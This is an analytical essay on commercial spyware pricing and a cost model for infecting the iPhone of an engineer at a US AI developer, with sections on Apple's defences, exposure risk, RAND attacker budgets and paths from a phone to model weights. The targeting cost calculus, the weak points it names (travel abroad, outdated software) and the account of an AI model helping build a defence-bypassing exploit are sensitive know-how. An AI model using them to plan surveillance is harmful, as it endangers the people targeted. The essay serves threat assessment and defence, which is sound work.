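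No contract can make a customer pay for all the damage its carelessness might cause. In September 2021 Apple repaired the flaws behind an iMessage attack. Two people familiar with the matter told Bing and Satter that the repair disabled both NSO's and QuaDream's spyware. The companies had developed similar attacks separately. A careless NSO customer could therefore have caused QuaDream's customers to lose access too.

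An infection allowance limits this risk directly. Slots limit it less well, since a customer can keep moving them to new phones. Their main purpose is probably to let the vendor charge more for the same exploits when an agency has many targets, because such an agency gets more out of the system and will pay more for it. Candiru capped only the slots, so it must have either accepted the risk of unlimited attempts or controlled it through rules that aren't in the published terms.

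Geographic limits work in a similar way. The same exploit usually works on either side of a border, but the licence restricts where the customer can use it. Before infecting a phone, Pegasus checked the country code of the target's number and the phone's current location against the list of permitted countries. The surcharge therefore pays mostly for permission. Vendors may also want compensation for the diplomatic trouble when a foreign government finds the spyware, and NSO probably needed the export authority's approval for each added country. Intellexa's 2022 surcharge was broader in one respect, because it covered phones with numbers from the five agreed countries wherever those phones were.

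### Why the prices differ

Zero-click access explains less of the price difference than its reputation suggests. In NSO's papers, "triggered" meant one-click and "covert" meant zero-click, so its standard European price covered one-click attacks. Adding zero-click attacks raised that price by $1 million to $1.5 million, or 14% to 21%. Intellexa charged much more per slot for one-click attacks alone. NSO's extra charge was modest for a feature that, by its executives' own account, Pegasus's value depended on. NSO may have needed zero-click attacks to win customers at all, and earned the money back through the basic price.

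A customer's wealth may matter more. NSO's reseller in France told investigators he thought the company had proposed a price of €60 million to €80 million to the French state, according to Layan and colleagues. That was $69 million to $91 million at the 2020 exchange rate, or ten to thirteen times the standard European price. It was also more than double the top of the range NSO's chief executive gave in court. President Emmanuel Macron vetoed the purchase in late 2020.

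But France was an unusual customer. Its domestic intelligence service, military intelligence directorate and justice ministry were all interested, and NSO had planned features for it, including an implant that would delete itself after a set time. A system for three agencies would have needed more slots. NSO charged Ghana $6 million in 2015, only $1 million less than the later European standard, which is evidence against a simple link between wealth and price. We don't know how many slots the French or Ghanaian system had, so we can't separate what a country could afford from how much it was buying.

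Resellers' commissions also distort the prices. The French reseller expected €50,000 to €65,000, less than a tenth of a percent of the price, while Ghana's reseller was to receive a quarter of the contract sum. Because of such differences, one government could pay a third more than another for an identical system from the same vendor. Candiru often negotiated through local intermediaries, according to Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, and the published terms of its €16 million offer don't show whether the price included a commission.

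Then there is the question of what a price counts. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Companies sell phone spy tech*, which carried the New York Times article of 2016, gave NSO's $650,000 as the price of spying on ten iPhone users. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Firm Offering iOS, Android Hacking Services* made it ten devices, and Gentile and colleagues ten infections. If each of the ten users had two iPhones, and the customer had to reinfect each phone once a month for a year, the entry price of $1.15 million would come to:

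- $115,000 per person
- $57,500 per phone
- about $4,800 per infection

Even a price per slot can mislead, because an operator may keep spying on someone after reassigning their slot to another target. Pegasus also collected passwords and login tokens from the phone, which the operator could use to keep reading the person's email or online backups. In a 2018 product description, NSO promised that information from such accounts could keep coming for months.

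### Have prices risen since 2016?

NSO's entry price of $7 million in 2018 to 2020 was 17% higher than its $6 million share of Ghana's December 2015 contract, and ordinary inflation accounts for nearly half of that increase. Measured from the $1.15 million entry price in the 2016 article, the increase would be sixfold, but that article appeared after the date of Ghana's contract. The proposals behind it may have been several years old, or may have described a much smaller system than Ghana's.

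Intellexa's two offers make a better comparison because they come from one vendor and describe similar products. The 2022 offer charged €3 million extra for persistence, up from €2.4 million in 2021, so its basic price of €8 million did not include it. How much the price per slot rose depends on which extras the customer wanted:

| | 2021, per slot | 2022, per slot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | €680,000 | €800,000 | 18% |
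| With persistence | €800,000 | €1.1 million | 38% |
| With persistence and phones abroad | €975,000 | €1.22 million | 25% |

The smaller order in 2022 could explain all three increases, especially since the extras cost the same however many slots a customer had. The bottom row also matches an option covering five foreign countries with the 2021 option, which listed no such limit.

Comparing different vendors doesn't show whether prices rose or fell over time, because the answer depends on the starting point. The price per slot almost quadrupled from Poland's purchase in 2017 to Intellexa's offer in 2022, but it fell by more than half from Candiru's offer in 2019 to the same Intellexa offer.

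There are good reasons to expect licence prices to rise. Amnesty International thinks the cost per infection will probably keep rising as reliable exploit chains become harder to build and maintain, and brokers have raised their public offers. But a vendor can spread the cost of a more expensive chain over more customers, and it has to compete with the dozens of other vendors that Google tracks, so its costs could rise for years without an increase in the licence price. Checking whether prices have risen would require several contracts from one vendor, for systems of the same size, signed in different years, and nobody has published such a series.

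### Which figures to trust

A signed contract is the best evidence of what a government agreed to pay, followed by sworn testimony about a standard price and then an opening offer. An official count of people targeted contains no price, but it is more useful than the others for calculating an average cost per person, because they show only what a customer was allowed to do.

A contract tends to overstate what the vendor charged, since the price may include a reseller's margin. It can also overstate what the government spent, as in Ghana, where the regulator paid only half. Over a longer period it understates what the government spends, because later maintenance and the customer's own staff cost extra. The contract may also describe the goods falsely. The Atlantic Council found that resellers in Mexico appeared to have written misleading contracts to hide what the product was and that it came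 from NSO.

NSO's $7 million is probably too low for a customer that wanted zero-click attacks or targets abroad, and too high for one that bargained well. The figure is also a recollection, but a press report from the period supports it. According to SecurityWeek, India's Economic Times wrote in 2019 that a Pegasus licence cost roughly $7 million to $8 million a year. If that is right, the standard price covered one year of use, although NSO's witness did not say so in her published testimony.

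An opening offer usually overstates the price of the basic system, because the buyer has not yet negotiated, and understates the final bill, because it leaves out the extras. QuaDream's brochure, which reportedly quoted less than the typical price, is an exception. The French figure is weaker evidence than any written offer, because it is one man's estimate of a proposal that the state never accepted.

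Poland's count could be too high or too low. *Almost 600 people targeted with Pegasus spyware under former Polish government* (Notes from Poland, 2024) reports that the services "applied" surveillance to 578 people, but not every attack necessarily succeeded. If some failed, the average cost per person successfully infected was higher than dividing by 578 suggests. Pegasus's own logs would give a worse count, because they also include phones that operators infected as tests. An official count can also miss people whose surveillance the services didn't record, which would make the calculated average too high.

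### What the known cases hide

At least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank. Public prices for phone spyware exist for fewer than ten governments. The comparison is rough because the 74 include buyers of forensics tools, which extract data from phones the police already hold and are usually cheaper than spyware. Even allowing for that, the public prices leave out most buyers.

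The prices that remain secret probably differ from the ones that are known. Poland's and Mexico's figures came out after a change of government, when the new leaders had reason to expose what the old ones had bought. Such disclosures are rare where one government stays in power for decades. The Atlantic Council notes that reliable evidence about resellers is scarce outside hacked or leaked files, official disclosures and unusually inventive research, so the least is probably known about discreet companies with loyal customers.

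This selection could bias the known prices up or down. They may be too high, because scandals draw attention to inflated contracts and the two proposals whose outcome is public, Intellexa's to Ukraine and NSO's to France, both failed, perhaps partly because of the price. But NSO's chief executive spoke of customers paying up to about $30 million, and the only signed Pegasus contract near that sum to become public is Mexico's, which passed through a suspected front company. The largest direct sales, possibly to wealthy states with many targets, are still secret.

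## The cost of reaching one engineer at an AI developer

Public price information has large gaps, but it is good enough for a rough estimate of what it costs to spy on one person. Suppose the target is an engineer at an American AI developer who lives in the United States and carries an iPhone with a US number. The buyer could be a state that already has a spyware system, a state that has to buy its first one, or a private client.

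### The calculation

A state that already has a system would pay:

C = (m × n ÷ p) + (s × t) + X

- C is the cost of spying on the engineer.
- m is the price of one more infection.
- n is the number of successful infections the state needs.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It counts as 1 if the vendor charges only for successful infections, as Intellexa did in 2021.
- s is the value of a slot for one week.
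- t is the number of weeks the engineer occupies the slot.
- X is the price of any extras the state still lacks, such as the right to attack foreign numbers.

Using a slot costs the state nothing if it would otherwise go unused. If every slot is in use, the price of an extra one is a reasonable estimate of s.

A state buying its first system would pay:

C = (E + X) ÷ q

Here E is the entry price and q is the chance that the system ever gets into the engineer's phone. The number of infections doesn't affect the cost because even QuaDream's offer, the smallest with a known allowance, included 50. Dividing by q matters because a state with a single target wastes everything it has paid if that phone withstands the attack, while a state with a hundred targets can still use the system on the other 99.

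### A state that already has a system

The inputs below come from vendors' prices from 2018 to 2021, not adjusted for inflation. We assume the phone restarts once a week, the implant doesn't survive a restart, and the state's licence already covers US numbers, so X is zero.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, price of one more infection | $0 | $10,600 | $44,000 |
| n, infections needed | 1 | 4 | 12 |
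| p, chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s, value of a slot per week | $0 | $2,150 | $9,000 |
| t, weeks | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| C, total cost | close to zero | about $51,000 | about $1.16 million |

In the low case, the state has an unused slot and some infections that would otherwise expire, so it pays only for its operators' time. The middle case uses Intellexa's 2021 price for an extra infection. For the slot, it uses €100,000, the most that an extra slot could have cost in Candiru's smaller expansion, and assumes that this covers a year. The high case uses QuaDream's average price per break-in and NSO's average price per slot. It assumes that half the attempts fail and that the vendor still charges for them.

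The high figure is probably an overestimate. QuaDream's $44,000 already covers a share of the whole system, so adding the value of a slot counts some costs twice. Without adding the slot's value, each successful infection still costs $88,000.

The state may also have to buy infections in bulk. An Intellexa customer that had used up its allowance would have had to buy a whole package for €900,000 (about $1.07 million) to get the four infections it needed.

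### A state buying its first system

QuaDream's $2.2 million is the lowest recorded entry price for a system with a known allowance. It is best treated as a minimum, because customers reportedly paid more and nobody has reported what QuaDream charged for use abroad.

The middle figure is €9.2 million (about $9.7 million), from Intellexa's 2022 offer, and includes the surcharge for five foreign countries. The high figure is €17.1 million ($20.2 million), from Intellexa's 2021 offer, and includes the option for foreign numbers.

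| Buyer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a system licensed for US numbers | close to zero | $51,000 | $1.16 million |
| State buying its first system | $2.2 million | $9.7 million | $20.2 million |
| Private client | no reliable price | no reliable price | no reliable price |

The second row assumes that the attack works (q = 1). But both Intellexa offers were for one-click attacks, and q would be close to zero for an engineer who never opened strange links. NSO's standard system with zero-click attacks and use abroad cost $9 million to $10.5 million, close to the middle figure, though its customers couldn't have used it on a US number. A state that built its own system would pay an estimated $9.3 million to $23.7 million in the first year. A first-time buyer would therefore probably spend around $10 million, and could easily spend twice that.

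The row for a private client has no figures because vendors say they refuse such customers, and because the one known attempt to sell a stolen copy of Pegasus, for $50 million, failed.

### What changes the result most

The next table starts from the middle case for a state that already has a system, $51,000, and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Range | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|
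| Missing licence for foreign numbers (X) | $0 to $4.1 million | $51,000 to $4.2 million |
| Price of one more infection (m) | $0 to $44,000 | $8,600 to $185,000 |
| Length of surveillance, with one infection a week (n and t) | 1 to 12 weeks | $12,750 to $153,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 1 to 0.5 | $51,000 to $93,400 |
| Value of the slot per week (s) | $0 to $9,000 | $42,400 to $78,400 |

The licence affects the cost far more than anything else. A state that bought spyware to watch its own citizens may have dozens of unused infections and still have to pay millions to use one on an American. At Intellexa's 2022 price for five countries, it would pay about $1.3 million, still 25 times the middle estimate.

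Of the prices, the choice of vendor affects a first-time buyer's total most. The total in the middle case is $9.7 million. Changing only the entry price lowers it to $3.5 million with QuaDream's price or raises it to $17.4 million with Intellexa's 2021 price. Changing only the cost of foreign numbers, from nothing to $4.1 million, gives totals from $8.4 million to $12.6 million.

The chance of success, q, could matter more than either. If q is one in two, the average cost of a success doubles to $19.4 million, and if q is one in ten, it rises to $97 million. No vendor publishes its success rate, so the engineer's own precautions are the best guide to q.

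### A US number and a trip abroad

A state whose only system is Pegasus can't add this engineer for $51,000, because NSO bars its foreign customers from attacking US phone numbers. The state would need a second vendor, and would then pay about as much as a first-time buyer. Candiru's proposal also excluded the United States, but Intellexa's 2021 offer did not.

A trip abroad can remove some of this protection. Intellexa's basic price covered local SIM cards in the customer's own country. If the engineer bought a SIM card there, the state might not need the €3.5 million option for foreign numbers. NSO's bar also applies to the number, not the person, although a Pegasus customer would still need a licence for the country where the phone was.

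The visited state also has more ways to reach the phone. It controls the local mobile operators, and its agents can get close to the engineer, which they could rarely do in California. Intellexa charged €950,000 for its Wi-Fi backpack, or about $1.1 million at the 2021 rate, which is within the range NSO's witness gave for adding zero-click attacks. Attacks on the phone's radio itself seem to be rarer. Apple said in its 2025 announcement, according to a passage a reader posted on Schneier's blog, that it had never observed a real zero-click attack purely through wireless proximity. That doesn't rule out the backpack, which may have worked by redirecting web traffic over Wi-Fi.

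### An updated iPhone

Researchers concluded that an attempt to hack two pro-democracy activists in Serbia failed because both had the latest iOS software on their iPhones, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The student activist whose iPhone was infected with Pegasus in December 2025 and January 2026 was probably running software more than seven months old. According to the Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), the attackers used a zero-click iMessage exploit that Apple seems to have blocked by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the attackers were still using an exploit that would have been worth little on the open market.

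The case is therefore good evidence that Pegasus still works on out-of-date phones, but not that it could have infected a fully updated one that winter. The Belgrade rector's phone was infected later, and the Citizen Lab reports that investigators found at least 14 other people in Serbia who were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026. Whoever was responsible probably did not pay a new entry price for each of them.

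Old software also exposes a phone to much cheaper attacks, so an attacker who finds the engineer's phone out of date may not need a vendor. In March 2026 Apple sent notifications urging owners of iPhones with old versions of iOS to update, according to heise online's *Apple*. In October, iVerify described another variant of the leaked DarkSword exploit chain, which still threatened iPhones without the latest patches (Mendes 2026, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones*).

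Updating doesn't stop an attack that uses a flaw Apple hasn't found. In September 2026, Meta reported a flaw in Apple's graphics software. It was the second zero-day of this kind that Apple had repaired that year, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*. Even the most careful user was exposed until Apple repaired it. But updating does mean that an attacker needs a current exploit chain to break into the engineer's phone, instead of one that criminals can download. Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for a current chain in 2024.

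### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode has the best public record of any protection on the iPhone. In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the setting turned on. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, said his team had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*.

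MacTrast's headline overstates the evidence. Both statements cover only detected attacks, and the most skilful attackers are the least likely to leave traces. But Amnesty International has no commercial stake in Lockdown Mode, and it examines the phones of people whom governments badly want to spy on. If vendors could routinely get past Lockdown Mode, Amnesty's researchers should have found a case by now.

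Apple offers researchers a bonus for getting past the setting, so it doesn't treat it as unbreakable. If a broker had to pay a similar bonus, the exploit chain in a state's own system would cost more, but a vendor could spread the extra cost over all its customers. The setting probably has a larger effect on q. A first-time buyer whose chance of success fell to one in ten would spend almost $100 million per success, and would have good reason to try something other than the phone.

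### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced a newer defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It is always on, so the engineer gets it by buying one of these phones. It is meant to stop memory corruption, in which an attacker tricks a program into reading or changing parts of the phone's memory that it shouldn't touch. Apple says all known spyware chains used against iPhones have relied on memory corruption.

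The phone attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory it hands out, and the processor blocks a program's request if it doesn't carry the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an attacker can't spill data from one into the next. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so old references to it no longer work. When the tags don't match, the phone can shut down the program, and the crash may leave a record for investigators.

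Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the company's own attack team tried to break the system between 2020 and 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real attackers had used, replacing flaws that no longer worked on the new phones with others. It could not get any of the chains working. Apple was testing its own product, but the result is more informative than a general promise because the attacks had worked on earlier iPhones.

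The security firm Calif has since got past the same defence on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, using an exploit that took full control of the computer. Calif found the flaws on 25 April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, and had a working exploit on 1 May. At NSO's spending of about $330,000 per employee, a week's work by the three people named in Calif's account would cost about $19,000. At the same rate, six to eighteen months of one engineer's time, the usual estimate for a zero-day exploit, would cost $165,000 to $495,000.

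That comparison makes the attack look easier than it would be. Calif's staff already had experience with this type of defence, and their exploit starts from an ordinary user account on the computer. Someone attacking the engineer's iPhone would first have to get code onto it remotely and break out of the sandbox. Calif's work shows that experts with a strong AI model can quickly build one difficult part of an exploit chain, but it doesn't show what the whole chain would cost.

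All the vendor prices in the estimate are older than this defence, so the estimate may be too low for an engineer with a new iPhone. Licence prices might still rise only modestly. If the price of a chain doubled from $7 million to $14 million and a vendor spread the increase across ten customers, each would pay $700,000 more, or about 7% of the middle estimate for a first-time buyer. A state that built its own system would have to pay the full $7 million increase itself.

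### Apple's threat notifications

Apple also warns people it believes have been targeted with spyware. It sent one round of warnings on 13 August 2026 and confirmed another on 31 October, each to people in 110 countries. Besides emailing the warnings, Apple now shows them on the phone's lock screen and in its settings, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026).

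A notification from Apple means an attack probably took place, but the attack may have failed. Apple doesn't disclose what it detected or who was responsible. The Citizen Lab still advises people to assume their phone is infected and to seek expert help at once. Its researcher John Scott-Railton said ordinary users have no other way of finding out for themselves, according to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026).

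A warning may reach the engineer too late, because an attacker who wanted only one copy of the phone's messages could finish within a day. But a warning can end a longer operation, and if the engineer gives the phone to researchers, the attacker may also lose the exploit. Notifications therefore raise the attacker's risk of getting caught more than they raise the price of an infection.

A state that already has a spyware system can add a relatively unimportant person as a target for a few thousand dollars. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that Apple tells people who receive its warnings that such attacks often cost millions of dollars. That is a fair description of the cost of an exploit chain or a first system, but it is a misleading guide to who might be a target.

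### The cost of getting caught

Either formula can include the expected cost of exposure, r × L, where r is the chance that someone discovers the operation and L is what the buyer then loses.

Suppose a state pays $7 million for a year of access and the vendor cuts it off after six months, so the loss, L, is $3.5 million. A 1% chance of discovery adds $35,000 to the expected cost of spying on the engineer. A 10% chance adds $350,000, almost seven times the middle estimate for the surveillance itself. A state with many other targets may therefore leave the engineer alone even though infecting the phone is cheap.

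Poland apparently lost its Pegasus licence over misuse, so a customer does risk losing access. A government would also find it hard to justify targeting an engineer. In 2019 NSO told a UN official that its contracts required customers to use its products against crime and terrorism. In a 2024 court filing it argued that senior government and military officials were also legitimate intelligence targets because of their positions, according to The Record's *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases*. Someone who trains AI models at a private company fits neither description, unless the customer claims that the person is a criminal.

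Vendors bear other costs, which they may pass on to customers or avoid by refusing certain targets. The US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO in 2021, citing evidence that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and officials (Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026)). NSO probably stops its foreign customers from targeting US numbers because it expects attacks on Americans to cost it more than any one customer would pay.

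Lawsuits are a less predictable deterrent. The jury originally awarded WhatsApp about $120,000 for each of the roughly 1,400 users attacked, more than twice the middle cost of spying on the engineer. The judge then cut the damages to about $3,200 per user. Legal fees and the injunction added to NSO's costs, but there is no public estimate of how much.

For a private client, the main cost of exposure is the risk of prison, where Aviram Azari was sent merely for arranging email hacking.

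### RAND's attacker budgets

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sorts possible attackers on AI companies into five categories and gives each a maximum budget for a single operation. These budgets can be compared with the estimated costs of breaking into the engineer's phone.

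| RAND's category | Maximum budget | What it would buy at the estimated prices |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | $1,000 | Less than one extra infection |
| Professionals acting on opportunity | $10,000 | Slightly less than one extra infection |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Surveillance of about 19 engineers, if the attacker already had a system |
| Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | One first system at the middle price |
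| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | About 100 first systems |

A criminal syndicate can't count on the third row, because vendors wouldn't sell it the system. Its $1 million budget is also less than half of QuaDream's entry price.

The budgets exclude what the attacker already owns. RAND warns against judging a state by what an attack would cost from scratch, for example by pricing a Chrome exploit at $500,000. A state that maintains such tools and uses them repeatedly pays much less for each attack. So the $51,000 estimate is the right one to compare with the budget of a state that already has a spyware system. It is about half a percent of the $10 million that RAND allows for an ordinary operation.

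The most capable states may not buy from vendors at all. A state in RAND's top category, with about 1,000 specialists working for years, can find its own exploits. The prices in the estimate are more useful for judging states with less technical skill, which can get closer to the leaders' capabilities by paying a vendor about $10 million.

### Have attackers targeted AI developers' staff?

The main public evidence about phones comes from iVerify, a company that sells phone security software (iVerify, 2025). In late 2024 and early 2025, it noticed extremely rare crashes on iPhones belonging to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. It traced the crashes to a flaw in how iMessage handled changes to a contact's nickname or picture.

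iVerify believed an attacker had targeted six devices. Four had crashes linked to the nickname flaw, and two showed clear signs of a successful attack. On one, many iMessage attachments were created and deleted within seconds of a crash, as if to remove traces. The company's announcement doesn't identify which phones belonged to AI company staff.

iVerify acknowledged that its evidence did not prove an attack. Apple repaired the flaw but disputed that anyone had used it to hack a phone, calling it a conventional software bug, according to Axios' *Possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S. discovered by researchers*. Both companies have an interest in their own version. The crashes appeared only on the phones of people whom a government might want to spy on, which is suspicious, but six phones are a small number on which to base a conclusion.

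All six people had some connection that might interest the Chinese government, and iVerify thought the circumstantial evidence could point to China. If iVerify was right, the attacker may have used its own exploits, in which case vendors' prices would be a poor guide to what the operation cost.

Attempts to reach AI companies and the people around them by other means are better documented. A hacking group aligned with China posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the passwords of AI policy experts (Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms (Associated Press (2026), in *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*). The charge is not proof of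 guilt, and the published account does not show that a foreign government was involved. But a hidden recorder can capture some of the same conversations as an infected phone, at a tiny fraction of the price.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence agencies to help protect them from foreign states. This shows that the companies take espionage seriously, but not that anyone has broken into their engineers' phones.

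### From a phone to a model

Breaking into an engineer's phone does not by itself give a government access to the company's models. The weights are on the company's servers, and the engineer may not have permission to copy them. An engineer who does have permission may still need a separate work computer or a colleague's approval. In its assessment of possible attacks, RAND counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, which excluded breaking into a random company device with no useful permissions.

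Breaking into an engineer's phone could still help an attacker steal model weights. Pegasus can collect passwords and login tokens, and it could let an operator listen to a meeting through the phone's microphone. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and planting someone among job applicants, and an attacker can combine several. The engineer's private messages might be useful for blackmail even if they contained nothing about work.

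The phone may be more valuable to someone who wants the company's ideas than to someone who wants its model weights. A later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress notes that they are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer could reveal an important training method in one chat with a colleague.

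A state that already has a system could afford to try several people. If only one phone in ten yielded anything useful, the middle estimate would rise from $51,000 to $510,000 per useful phone. That is still less than a tenth of what a first-time buyer would probably pay to reach one engineer.
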